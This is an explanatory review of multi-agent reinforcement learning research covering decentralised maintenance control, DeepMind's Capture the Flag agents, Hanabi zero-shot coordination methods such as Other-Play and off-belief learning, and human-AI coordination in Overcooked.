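### The price of separate control

*The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) uses problems small enough to calculate how far teams fall short of the best possible play, which neither MAT nor the piano study shows. A machine has four parts that wear out, and one agent looks after each. At every step, each agent can do nothing, inspect its part or repair it, so there are 3⁴ = 81 joint actions. Repairs and inspections cost money, and a breakdown of the whole machine costs far more.

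The machine works as long as at least k of its four parts do. If k is 4, the machine needs every part, so each agent should maintain its own part regardless of what the others do. If k is 1, the cheapest plan is to maintain two parts and let the other two fail, so whether a repair is worthwhile depends on what the other agents are doing.

Bhustali and colleagues used a planning program with complete knowledge of the rules to find a nearly optimal central policy, with cost C*. They define the price of decentralisation as the extra cost of a learned policy, C, as a percentage:

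(C − C*) / C* × 100%

The table applies the same measure to central learners as well. It uses the best of ten runs for each method.

| Parts needed | Joint DDQN | Joint actor–critic | DCMAC | MAPPO | Independent PPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 3 of 4 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 2 of 4 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 5.3 | 4.1 |
| 1 of 4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 6.8 | 7.4 | 8.6 | 12.5 |

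The first two methods are central controllers that choose among all 81 joint actions. DCMAC gives every agent the whole team's information but draws each agent's action separately. The last three use only each agent's own information during play. Across the seven methods that pick actions separately, including three not shown here, the average loss rose from 0.3% when every part was needed to 10.3% when one part was enough.

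Joint actor–critic and DCMAC are the most useful pair to compare because they have the same information and learn in much the same way, but only joint actor–critic chooses the actions together. When one part was enough, choosing them together reduced the loss from 6.8% to 1.0%. The best DCMAC policy maintained only one part, while the best central policies maintained two. When three or four parts were needed, DCMAC did as well as the central learner or slightly better.

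In principle, DCMAC could have matched the central policy here too, but it had trouble finding the right plan. The same thing happened in the climbing game, where both central learners always reached the best joint action and DCMAC always settled on the one with a reward of 7.

Sharing information did not help much by itself. When one part was enough, one method not in the table lost 6.3%, slightly less than DCMAC, although each of its agents knew only the condition of its own part. The agents had learned a convention in which two of them repaired their parts every five steps, at different times, though neither had a clock, and the other two did nothing.

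Central learning was not reliable either, because in some runs the joint actor–critic also maintained only one part. The best-run figures don't show this. Bhustali and colleagues trained MAPPO and independent PPO for 20 million steps and the other methods for 2.5 million, because the first two cannot reuse old data as freely. They also tuned all the methods on the machine that needs three parts, so the settings may have been poor for some of the other machines.

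A controller can list every joint action for four parts, but for 20 parts there would be about 3.5 billion joint actions. Bhustali and colleagues conclude that central control cannot scale to large systems. Their study did not include a controller like MAT, which would need only 60 outputs for 20 parts and could still make each repair depend on the ones already chosen.

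## Capture the Flag: agents with separate networks and separate views

Most of the teammates described so far had the same weights or received much the same observations, but each of DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents had its own neural network and saw only its own character's screen. Each agent's teammates also changed from one game to the next. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes the agents, and Science published the final version in May 2019. Among the large projects, this one came closest to a team of separately trained agents, though the networks were not completely independent of one another.

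### One screen per agent

Capture the Flag is a mode of Quake III Arena, a first-person shooting game from 1999. Each team has a flag at its base. To score, a player carries the enemy's flag home and touches their own team's flag, which must be at the base. Players can tag opponents, who then drop any flag they are carrying and return to their base after a delay. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. DeepMind trained its agents in teams of two, on randomly generated indoor mazes and hilly outdoor maps.

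Each agent received an 84-by-84-pixel image 15 times a second and chose one of 540 combinations of turning, moving, jumping and tagging. It could not send messages. It also could not see a teammate who was behind it or behind a wall, whereas the five Dota 2 heroes shared everything their team could see. The agents had one source of common knowledge, the flag status shown on every player's screen, so an agent could learn that someone had taken a flag without seeing it happen.

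### Learning within an agent and across the population

DeepMind trained 30 agents at the same time. For each game, it picked one agent at random and three others likely to be an even match for it, then split the four at random into two teams. No agent appeared twice in the same game, so teammates always had separate networks. Each agent played about 450,000 games, or four years of continuous play.

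Agents that learned only from winning and losing made no progress. A game contains 4,500 decisions, and the learning method valued a reward 1% less for every step of delay. A reward seven seconds away was worth only about 35% as much as an immediate one, and the final result counted for practically nothing at the start of a game. So each agent also had an internal reward that gave a value to each of 13 events. The table shows some of them, with the points that Quake itself awards.

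| Event | Sign of the internal reward | Quake's own points |
|---|---|---|
| The agent captures the flag | + | 6 |
| Its teammate captures the flag | + | 5 |
| The agent picks up the flag | + | 1 |
| Its teammate picks up the flag | + | 0 |
| The agent tags an opponent carrying the flag | + | 2 |
| The opponents capture the flag | − | 0 |

The designers fixed only the signs. Each agent began with random values between 0.1 and 10, and two kinds of learning then worked together. Within an agent, reinforcement learning adjusted the network to maximise the average of

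w(ρ₀) + γw(ρ₁) + γ²w(ρ₂) + …

where ρₜ is the event at step t, w is the agent's table of values and γ is 0.99. Across the population, a slower process looked for tables and training settings that made the agent's team more likely to win.

This slower process is called population-based training. From time to time, it estimated the chance that two copies of one agent would beat two copies of another. If the estimate fell below 70%, the losing agent copied the winner's weights, internal rewards and settings. Each copied reward or setting then had a 5% chance of changing by up to 20%, and the agent trained for at least 1,000 games before changing again.

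OpenAI set by hand how much each Dota hero should gain from its teammates' success. In Capture the Flag, evolution could set this amount separately for each agent, because the table included events caused by the teammate. Early in training, the agents placed a high value on picking up the enemy's flag. That value later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an enemy capture both doubled.

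### A memory with two speeds

Each agent's memory had a fast part that updated at every step and a slow part that updated once every 5 to 20 steps, or every 0.3 to 1.3 seconds. Evolution chose the interval. The slow part predicted the values of a set of internal variables that determined the agent's action, and the fast part corrected the prediction using the latest image. If P is the prediction and Q the corrected version, training maximised

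expected reward − D(Q, P)

where D measures how far apart the two are. The fast part therefore had a reason to depart from the prediction only when this brought enough extra reward, which favours consistent sequences of actions over constant changes of direction.

The network could also store earlier experiences and look them up again. On indoor maps, once an agent had found the entrances to both bases, it mostly recalled memories formed at those entrances. Memory matters for a team without shared vision because each agent has to learn the layout of an unfamiliar map on its own.

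### What changing teammates prevent

Two agents that always play together can fix their roles in advance, like the two robots at the narrow door. This works less well when teammates change. Suppose 15 of the 30 agents always attacked and the other 15 always defended. An agent with a randomly chosen teammate would get one with the opposite role only 52% of the time (15 of 29 cases). An agent that noticed what its teammate was doing and took the other role would win more often, so training should favour this behaviour.

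Rotation does not remove habits that the whole population shares. If all 30 agents followed the rule that the player nearer home defends, it would work with every teammate they met in training but might fail with an outsider. Smithsonian Magazine reported one habit that required a teammate. The agents had found a bug that produced a burst of speed when one shot the other in the back.

The copying also made the agents more alike. IEEE Spectrum noted that the agents could specialise a little because each developed its own policy, but that copying limited this. Two agents have identical weights immediately after copying, and they differ later only because they learn from different games with slightly different rewards. Some teammates must therefore have been closely related, and Jaderberg and colleagues list the difficulty of keeping a population diverse as a limitation of their method. The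 agents were more separate than the five copies in OpenAI Five, but much less so than agents from different training runs.

### People as teammates and opponents

Forty people with experience of first-person games took part in DeepMind's tournament. After two practice games against scripted bots, each played seven games in randomly chosen teams, with people or agents as teammates and opponents. They did not know which were which and could not talk to each other. All the maps were new to both people and agents.

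On average, two people captured 16 fewer flags per game than two agents. People beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and then only in 5% of games. Jaderberg and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents could cooperate with teammates they had never met. But the agents were also much better players than most of the people, so replacing a person with an agent would strengthen a team even if the agent ignored its partner.

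The ratings don't separate these two effects either. Jaderberg and colleagues used the Elo system from chess and assumed that a team's rating is the sum of its members' ratings:

P(blue wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(B − R)/400))

Here B and R are the total ratings of the blue and red teams. A player has the same rating whoever its teammate is, so the formula doesn't account for pairs that play especially well or badly together. In the wider evaluation, agents from different training runs played on the same team, but the ratings average over these partnerships and do not show whether incompatible habits hurt any of them.

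*Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) provides more direct evidence from a survey in which human participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the other people. The participants hadn't been told which players were agents, so the label "AI" should have had little influence. Still, people may give a high rating to any teammate who captures many flags, and the ban on talking removed the usual way human teammates cooperate.

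The agents also reacted faster and tagged more accurately than people overall. They tried to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for people, and hit 80% of the time, compared with 48%. People were better at long range, probably because they had a sharper picture and finer control. When DeepMind reduced the agents' accuracy to about the human level, the agents still won around 90% of their games against a scripted bot team, down from nearly all. DeepMind later trained agents with a built-in delay of 267 milliseconds. These agents no longer tagged more opponents than people did, but strong human players won only 21% of their games against them, and intermediate players won 12%.

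Two professional games testers, who could talk freely, looked for weaknesses in a fixed pair of agents. After six hours on a single complex map, they were winning consistently. They had studied and mapped the agents' preferred routes and agreed on how to carry the flag around them. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of games and drew 6.3%, even after 12 hours of practice in total. Their success on the single map shows that the agents had predictable habits that two people planning together could exploit. It doesn't show how much the planning contributed, since the testers, unlike the agents, could also learn from one game to the next.

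### Following, waiting and defending

Jaderberg and colleagues looked for patterns of behaviour without defining them in advance. They cut recorded games into two-second pieces and described each step by 56 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the teammate was visible and who had each flag. A neural network compressed each piece into 128 numbers, and a statistical method sorted the results into 32 groups. The researchers then watched what the agents did in the groups and named them.

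Three groups of behavior involve the team. In one, an agent follows its teammate. In another, it waits at the enemy base while its teammate carries the flag, which will reappear there as soon as the teammate scores. In the third, it stays home to defend. The agents learned to wait at the enemy base early in training. Following became very common midway through and then almost disappeared. DeepMind attributes this to the agents learning to divide the work. Defending became more common again near the end, as the penalty for enemy captures grew.

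Researchers disagreed about whether this was teamwork. In The New York Times' *DeepMind Can Now Beat Us at Multiplayer Games, Too* (2019), Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech argued that the agents were not really collaborating, because they only reacted to the game and did not exchange messages. Jaderberg replied that waiting at the enemy base makes sense only if an agent relies on its teammates to bring the other flag home. Requiring messages seems too strict, since people can cooperate in silence. A better test would be whether the agent stops waiting when its teammate is bad at scoring. If it doesn't, waiting might just be a habit that works on average with any competent partner. The recordings don't show how the behaviour changed with the partner, because both teammates in those games were copies of the same agent.

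The agents' networks encoded information about the teammate. Jaderberg and colleagues trained simple classifiers to answer 40 questions about the game from an agent's memory alone, each at five points in time. The questions included "Do I have the flag?" and "Did I see my teammate recently?" Agents learned about flags first and about the teammate later. One neuron was active only when the teammate was carrying the flag. This information was spread over many neurons after 45,000 games, but could be read from a single neuron by about 200,000 games.

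As with OpenAI Five's decoders, finding information in an agent's memory doesn't prove that the agent acts on it. The agent also didn't need to see its teammate to have this information, because if the screen shows that the enemy's flag is gone and the agent isn't carrying it, the teammate probably is.

### Which parts of the method mattered

Jaderberg and colleagues measured cooperation without opponents by having pairs of identical agents fetch flags on new maps. Each row of the table includes the improvements from the rows above it.

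| Agent | What changes | Flags per match |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play with Quake's points | One network plays all four characters in training | 9 |
| Population with Quake's points | 30 networks with changing teammates and evolving settings | 14 |
| Population with evolved rewards | Each agent has its own internal reward | 23 |
| Full agent | Two-speed memory | 37 |

Scripted bots fetched 14 flags. None of the agents in the table had trained on this task, and a full agent that had trained on it reached 44. The memory and the evolved rewards made the largest differences, though a pair can also fetch more flags because each agent navigates better on its own.

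The first two rows compare one shared network with a population of separate ones, and the population did better. In StarCraft battles, by contrast, giving each unit its own network sharply reduced the number of wins. Both results can be right, because each StarCraft network learned from only a fraction of the team's experience, while each Capture the Flag agent trained for two billion steps, or 60 billion across the population. The second row also introduces new teammates, new opponents and evolving settings at once. DeepMind's ablations did not include a population with fixed teammates, so they don't show how much rotating teammates contributed.

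### Population size on its own

In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021) varied the population size but did not use evolution. They used four simple grid games, including a version of Capture the Flag. With a population of one, the same network plays every character.

They measured diversity by the chance that two randomly chosen agents would pick different actions in the same situation. Larger populations were more diverse in all four games, but performed better in only two. Capture the Flag was one of them:

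| Agents in the population | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 751 |
| 2 | 936 |
| 4 | 1,042 |
| 8 | 1,123 |
| 16 | 1,145 |

On the usual Elo scale, increasing the population from one agent to two corresponds to winning about 74% of games against the smaller population, while increasing it from eight to 16 corresponds to winning only about 53%. Population size made no significant difference in a game about picking apples or in one about moving through traffic.

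This is better evidence that a population can help, but it doesn't show that varied teammates were the reason, since the opponents varied too. In the Capture the Flag tests, both members of a team came from the same population, so no agent had to work with a teammate from outside it.

Varied maps mattered at least as much as changing teammates. Agents trained on a single map were rated 258 on new maps, while those trained on 10,000 maps were rated 1,369. Many of the fixed habits that changing teammates discourage would probably also fail on unfamiliar maps.

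### From flags to football

DeepMind reported that it had extended the agents to the full game of Quake III, which has more weapons and ways to play. The agents were beginning to challenge its own researchers there, according to the company. DeepMind also used populations of learning agents for AlphaStar, but only to supply opponents. Research on simulated football developed the idea of changing teammates further.

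Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, trained 32 agents in two-against-two matches, drawing all four players at random for each match. The players were simple bodies that could accelerate, turn and jump. Evolution again adjusted the rewards, shifting them from immediate individual goals towards the result of the match. The agents first moved at random, then all chased the ball, and finally showed signs of cooperation. Liu and colleagues also compared an agent's policy with the policy it would have followed in an altered situation. The agent that waits at the enemy base still needs to be tested in this way.

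In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2021), the players had human-like bodies with 56 controllable joints. They learned to move by imitating recordings of people, then practised skills such as dribbling and shooting, and finally played full matches in a population. Over time they played less individualistically, passing the ball, taking up defensive positions and running into open space.

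Both kinds of footballer received the positions of the ball and the other players directly, so they had less to find out than the Capture the Flag agents. This can affect teamwork. Liu and colleagues think that because their humanoids never had to keep the play in view, they had less reason to run backwards or hang back.

More recent work has moved to larger teams and to real robots. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Real-Time Decision-Making in Robotic Soccer for Virtual Environments* (2025) reports that simulated robots in teams of four came to specialise in different roles. On real pitches, teamwork has depended more on rules written by people. In *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2025), a hand-written program assigned the robots' roles during RoboCup matches. Only the main attacker could use the learned policy, while the program directed its teammates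 to walk into position, block or pass.

### Teammates from outside the population

Ad hoc teamwork means playing with unfamiliar partners without a chance to practise together first. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) explains that researchers in this field control only one member of the team and have to work with the others as they are. Jaderberg and colleagues described their goal in similar terms, and the people in their tournament were the clearest case of outsiders on an agent's team.

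Training in a population is now a standard way to prepare an agent for such partners, but it is only a partial solution. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) notes that these agents still have trouble cooperating reliably with new partners and sometimes adapt too closely to their training partners. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) adds that the approach is often specific to one task and that the agents adjust little to partners unlike those in training. The Melting Pot 2.0 test suite checks for this weakness by placing agents among unfamiliar populations in more than 250 scenarios.

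## Hanabi and Overcooked: partners from different training runs

Most of the teams described so far learned together, and many were copies of one network. To test how much their teamwork depends on this, researchers can use cross-play: they train the same kind of agent twice from different random weights, then put one agent from each run on the same team, keeping everything else the same. Swapping partners this way made no consistent difference to the predators on the grid, which could each hunt alone. In the card game Hanabi, agents that score nearly perfectly with their training partners can score almost nothing in cross-play.

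### The rules of Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative game for two to five players. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team builds one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for each card it adds, for a maximum of 25. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see everyone's cards but their own. In a two-player game, each hand has five cards.

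On each turn, a player does one of three things:

- Give a hint. The player names a colour or a number and points out all of a teammate's cards that match. At least one card must match, and the hint uses up one of the team's eight hint tokens.
- Play a card. If the card is not the next one in its stack, the team loses both the card and one of its three lives.
- Discard a card, which recovers a hint token.

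After playing or discarding, the player draws a new card. A team that loses all three lives scores 0 under the official rules, though in some studies it keeps its points.

*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) calculates that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game. The team starts with eight hint tokens, can recover up to 17 by discarding, and gets up to four more for completing stacks. This is too few to tell the players both the colour and the number of all 25 cards needed. People therefore infer more from a hint than its literal content. If a teammate points out a single red card for no obvious reason, the card is probably playable.

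A central controller would see both hands and not need hints. Hanabi is a larger version of the example in which only one player sees the coin, except that Hanabi players can pass information through their moves. They also take turns, so unlike the robots at the narrow door, they never have to choose at the same moment. But the player giving a hint and the player receiving it must interpret it the same way.

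### How "red" comes to mean "play your newest card"

*Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a convention that agents learned in self-play. A hint of "red" or "yellow" meant that the partner's newest card was playable, whatever its colour. The partner played that card after more than 80% of such hints.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how two copies of a network can arrive at such a rule. Suppose a player's newest card is playable 30% of the time, and a successful play scores 1 while a failed one scores −1. If "red" hints are unrelated to the newest card, playing it after such a hint scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so the receiving copy learns not to play it.

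But an untrained network's hints are unlikely to be perfectly even. Suppose it happens to hint "red" 30% of the time when the partner's newest card is playable, and 10% of the time when it is not. After a "red" hint, the chance that the newest card is playable is then

(0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.09 / 0.16 = 0.5625

Playing the card now earns 0.5625 − 0.4375 = 0.125 on average, so the receiving copy learns to play it. Once it does, a "red" hint at the wrong time makes the team lose a life, so the hinting copy learns to avoid such hints. This makes playing the newest card after "red" even safer. If the early accident had favoured blue, "blue" would have come to mean this instead.

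The use of two colours is probably practical, because a player can only name a colour that the partner holds. Red is missing from 31% of starting hands, but only 7% lack both red and yellow.

Suppose a game has just begun and the receiver holds, from oldest to newest, a red 4, a blue 3, a white 2, a green 3 and a yellow 1. The yellow 1 is playable, so the partner hints "red". Literally, this means only that the oldest card is red and the others are not.

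| Receiver | What it does after "red" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the same network | Plays its newest card | The yellow 1 scores a point |
| An agent from a run where colour hints mark playable cards | Plays the red card | The red 4 fails and the team loses a life |
| An agent from a run where "red" means "discard your oldest card" | Discards the red 4 | The team loses a useful card |

Real agents misread one another in the same way. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that named a particular colour to tell its partner to discard the first card. A partner from a different training run took this as an instruction to play the second card.

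People use conventions too, but some are much easier to guess than others. *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020) notes that players can start hinting mainly at playable cards without discussing it. A rule that links an arbitrary colour to a position in the hand can also work very well, but only if everyone agrees on it beforehand.

### What the self-play score leaves out

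Bard and colleagues tested two learning methods whose agents averaged 20.64 and 22.73 points in two-player Hanabi self-play. Teams of agents from different training runs scored only slightly above zero. Hu and colleagues found a similar gap with a stronger method, the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD). Its agents averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves and 2.52 with agents from other training runs.

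In these tests, the shared training run served as an agreement made in advance. The copies had developed a common meaning for "red" during training, without being told one. A self-play score measures how well an agent plays when such an agreement is in place, so it is a poor guide to how the agent will play with other partners.

Hand-written programs show how much players can achieve by agreeing on a code. Bard and colleagues tested one called HatBot, which plays in teams of five with four cards each. The hinting player works out the best action for each of the other four, converts the actions to numbers and adds them up, starting again from zero whenever the total passes a fixed limit. The choice of hint encodes the result. Each teammate can see the other three hands, so it can subtract their numbers and recover its own. One hint therefore gives instructions to four players, but a teammate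 who doesn't know the code can't use them. HatBot averaged 22.56 points and a bot based on a similar idea averaged 24.89, while the best learning method averaged 16.80.

Cross-play scores also depend on how different the training runs are. The 12 SAD agents that averaged 2.52 points together differed in network design as well as in their random starting weights. Another agent in the same study, also trained by self-play, averaged 20.99 points with partners that differed from it only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and other chance events in training. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) therefore pairs agents that differ in the type of memory network and details of the training code, as well as in seed, in another cooperative card game called Yokai.

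### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues proposed Other-Play, a method designed to keep agents from settling on rules that a stranger could not guess. They explain it with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. If both choose the same lever, they receive 0.9 points for one special lever and 1 point for any of the others.

Self-play agents learn to choose one of the nine levers worth 1 point, because this gives the highest score when the partner is a copy. But nothing distinguishes these nine levers, so an agent from another run may well choose a different one. If two agents from different runs each pick one of the nine at random, they match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. Both can identify the special lever without any agreement, so choosing it gives them 0.9 points every time.

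Other-Play finds this solution by relabelling the game at random during training. Let φ be a relabelling that leaves the rules unchanged, such as swapping two of the nine equal levers. Ordinary self-play looks for a pair of policies with the highest score J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play instead maximises

the average over all φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where φ(π₂) is the partner's policy with its labels changed. A policy that picks one of the equal levers now matches its relabelled partner only one time in nine, even in training, while the special lever still pays 0.9.

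In Hanabi, only the colour labels can change. The five colours can be rearranged in 120 ways, and each player gets its own random arrangement in every training game. One player's "red" may be the other's "blue", so the players cannot learn to use "red" to mean "play your newest card". Numbers keep their meaning because the stacks have to go from 1 to 5.

Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play with and without an extra training task in which the agent predicts whether its cards are playable. They found that this task encouraged agents to rely more on what hints literally reveal.

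| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods get almost the same scores in self-play, but in cross-play the best one scores nearly nine times as much as the worst.

Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with an ordinary self-play agent. In these tests, teams kept their points even if they lost all three lives. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and lost all their lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games with the self-play agent. Two different people played each deck, one with each agent. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two.

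Other-Play removes only the conventions that depend on the labels it changes. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are rearranged. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) describes how an Other-Play agent hints "3" when the red stack has reached 2 and its partner draws a red 3. The partner then plays the card, assuming it is the 3 the team needs. Other-Play also requires designers to know which relabellings leave the game unchanged, which is easy for the colours in Hanabi but may be hard in a game with less obvious symmetries.

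### Off-belief learning

A second method changes how agents interpret one another's past actions. If a player says a card is green, the card is certainly green. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) calls this grounded information. The other player may also infer from their partner's habits that the card must be playable, but that inference may be wrong if the partner is a stranger.

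Off-belief learning starts with a fixed policy π₀, usually one that acts at random, and learns a new policy π₁. At every step, the agent estimates the hidden cards as if everyone had followed π₀ up to now, and values its actions as if everyone will follow π₁ from now on:

Q(a | history) = the average reward from taking a and then following π₁, over the hidden cards that would be likely if π₀ had produced the history

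In the "red" example, the convention began when an uneven habit raised the chance that the newest card was playable from 30% to 56%. An off-belief agent ignores such habits because it interprets each hint as if a random player had given it. The chance therefore stays at about 30%, where playing the newest card still loses 0.4 on average, so the convention cannot begin. The agent still learns to give useful hints, because it expects its partner to act sensibly on what they literally reveal.

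Hu and colleagues use a small game to show why both halves of this rule matter. Alice can see whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob cannot. Alice can switch on a lamp without penalty, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet, or end the game and earn 1 point. Bob can then guess, which earns 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or stop and earn half a point.

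Self-play agents use the lamp as a code and score 10. But in some runs a lit lamp means "cat" and in others "dog", so pairs from different runs score 10 about half the time and −10 the rest. To an off-belief Bob, the lamp carries no information. Guessing would score ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 0 on average, so he would end the game for half a point instead. If Alice removes the barrier, Bob can see the pet and guess correctly, and they score 10 − 5 = 5. All off-belief agents learn to do this, so they score 5 with any off-belief partner. An Alice who also expected random actions in the future would end the game, because a random Bob would not use the information.

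Once π₁ is learned, the method can start again with π₁ as the fixed policy. A level-2 agent interprets its partner's actions as those of a sensible level-1 player. If the partner avoids a move that looks good, it probably knows something about the cards that makes the move bad. Each further level adds another round of such reasoning. The agents develop conventions this way. Separate runs should develop the same ones, because Hu and colleagues prove that each level has only one solution for a given starting policy and amount of randomness in the agent's choices.

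| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With a bot that imitates people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 scores nearly 21 points without relying on conventions. The best two-player agents average about 24.6, so conventions seem to add only three or four points for a team that shares them. SAD agents lose more than 20 points when their conventions don't match.

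The proof covers only games in which players take turns. Two robots choosing simultaneously at the narrow door have no past actions to interpret, so off-belief learning works just like self-play, and separate training runs could still disagree about who goes first. If the calculation puts one robot's choice before the other's, the method again has a single solution, but the designers must agree on the order.

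### Testing with stand-ins for people

Tests with people are slow and hard to repeat, and for years each research group used its own private bots instead. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) introduced a common test in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. They collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from an online Hanabi site whose players follow the written H-group conventions.

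A network trained only to imitate these games responded poorly to situations missing from the data. In three-player games with copies of itself, it scored 0 about 70% of the time. Dizdarević and colleagues trained the imitators further by self-play, with a penalty for departing from human habits. The resulting bots, called human proxies, almost never scored 0. In two-player games, they picked the same action as the person in 63% of the situations tested.

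To stop researchers from training on the proxies, Dizdarević and colleagues keep them on their own server. A research group registers its experiment in advance and gets 1,000 games. It may train its agents on a public sample of 3,079 human games. These were the first two-player results:

| Method | Mean score with the proxies | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 |
| Training with an imitator of the public games | 19.41 | 20 |
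| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
| Imitation of the public games alone | 2.12 | 0 |
| The proxies themselves | 22.76 | 23 |

Off-belief learning did best without any human games. Other-Play's median is much higher than its mean, which suggests that many of its games went fairly well while others ended in a score of zero. Fictitious co-play trains one agent with a large population of partners, here 36 self-play agents at four stages of training. It did only slightly better than Other-Play, so training with many partners is not enough if their conventions are unlike people's.

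Dizdarević and colleagues say that the ultimate test is games with real people rather than proxies. People also find unfamiliar partners difficult. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), experts with more than 500 hours of Hanabi experience played with strangers, and two AI agents did better overall than the experts. The experts were ahead when their partners were also experts, although each group played only a few games.

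### An agreement in writing

Human players can share conventions without training together, because they can read them. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, tried this with language models that write programs to play Hanabi. A model had two hours to write a program, test it with copies of itself and improve it. The finished program then played without the model's help. Each run started from scratch with differently worded instructions, and some runs also received a description of the basic H-group conventions.

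Chirra and colleagues tested the programs with the human proxies and with Will-Hanabi, a hand-written bot that follows the same basic conventions. The table shows average scores for some of the methods.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play with other runs | With human proxies | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play (independent PPO) | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play with a strong push towards random actions | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
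| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| The same model, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

High cross-play is necessary for playing well with strangers, as Chirra and colleagues note, but the second row shows that it is not sufficient. Rewarding the network for keeping its actions varied during training made separate runs almost perfectly compatible, but the agents did worse with the human proxies than ordinary self-play agents did. Runs of one algorithm can agree because the algorithm always leads to the same habits, which a partner from elsewhere may not share.

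Written conventions raised Fable's score with Will-Hanabi from 14.87 to 20.25, close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with a copy of itself. Fable and the bot had never trained together, so here the written conventions substituted for the shared training that copies have. The conventions did not help with the human proxies, perhaps because the proxies had learned from players who mix and adapt them.

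The programs were worse than trained networks at drawing conclusions from a long series of moves. Chirra and colleagues therefore trained a network by self-play with an added reward for choosing the same actions as the program. The reward steered the network towards one set of conventions, and self-play taught it to use them well. In the last row, this network scores slightly higher with Will-Hanabi than Will-Hanabi does with itself.

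### Two cooks who both see the whole kitchen

Hanabi players need conventions because they can't see their own cards. But mismatched habits can also make a team fail when its members see everything. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) studied this with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked.

In Overcooked, two cooks work in a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. At each step, each cook moves in one of four directions, stays put, or uses whatever is in front of them. The five kitchens have different layouts. In one, the cooks easily bump into each other, and in another, neither can finish a soup alone.

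The cooks in Overcooked see the same things, receive the same reward and have no opponents, so separate instances can do as well as a central controller if they follow the same plan. If their score drops when a partner is changed, hidden information cannot be the reason.

Carroll and colleagues compared three main kinds of agent:

- A planner calculates the best joint plan for both cooks and carries out its own part.
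- Self-play agents practise with copies of themselves or, in a related version, with a small population of agents.
- Human-aware agents practise with a network that imitates people. Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and trained this network on roughly half of them.

They first paired the agents with copies of themselves and with a second imitation network, trained on the rest of the human games. The self-play agents did very well with their copies, but with the imitation network they struggled to match an agent that just copied human behaviour. The human-aware agents did much better with the imitation network.

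Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The human-aware agents scored higher than both kinds of self-play agent in three kitchens and about the same as the better kind in the other two. The gap was smaller than in games with the imitator, probably because people noticed their partner's habits and adjusted to them. The researchers did not test the planner with people, so its results with "human" partners come only from games with the imitator.

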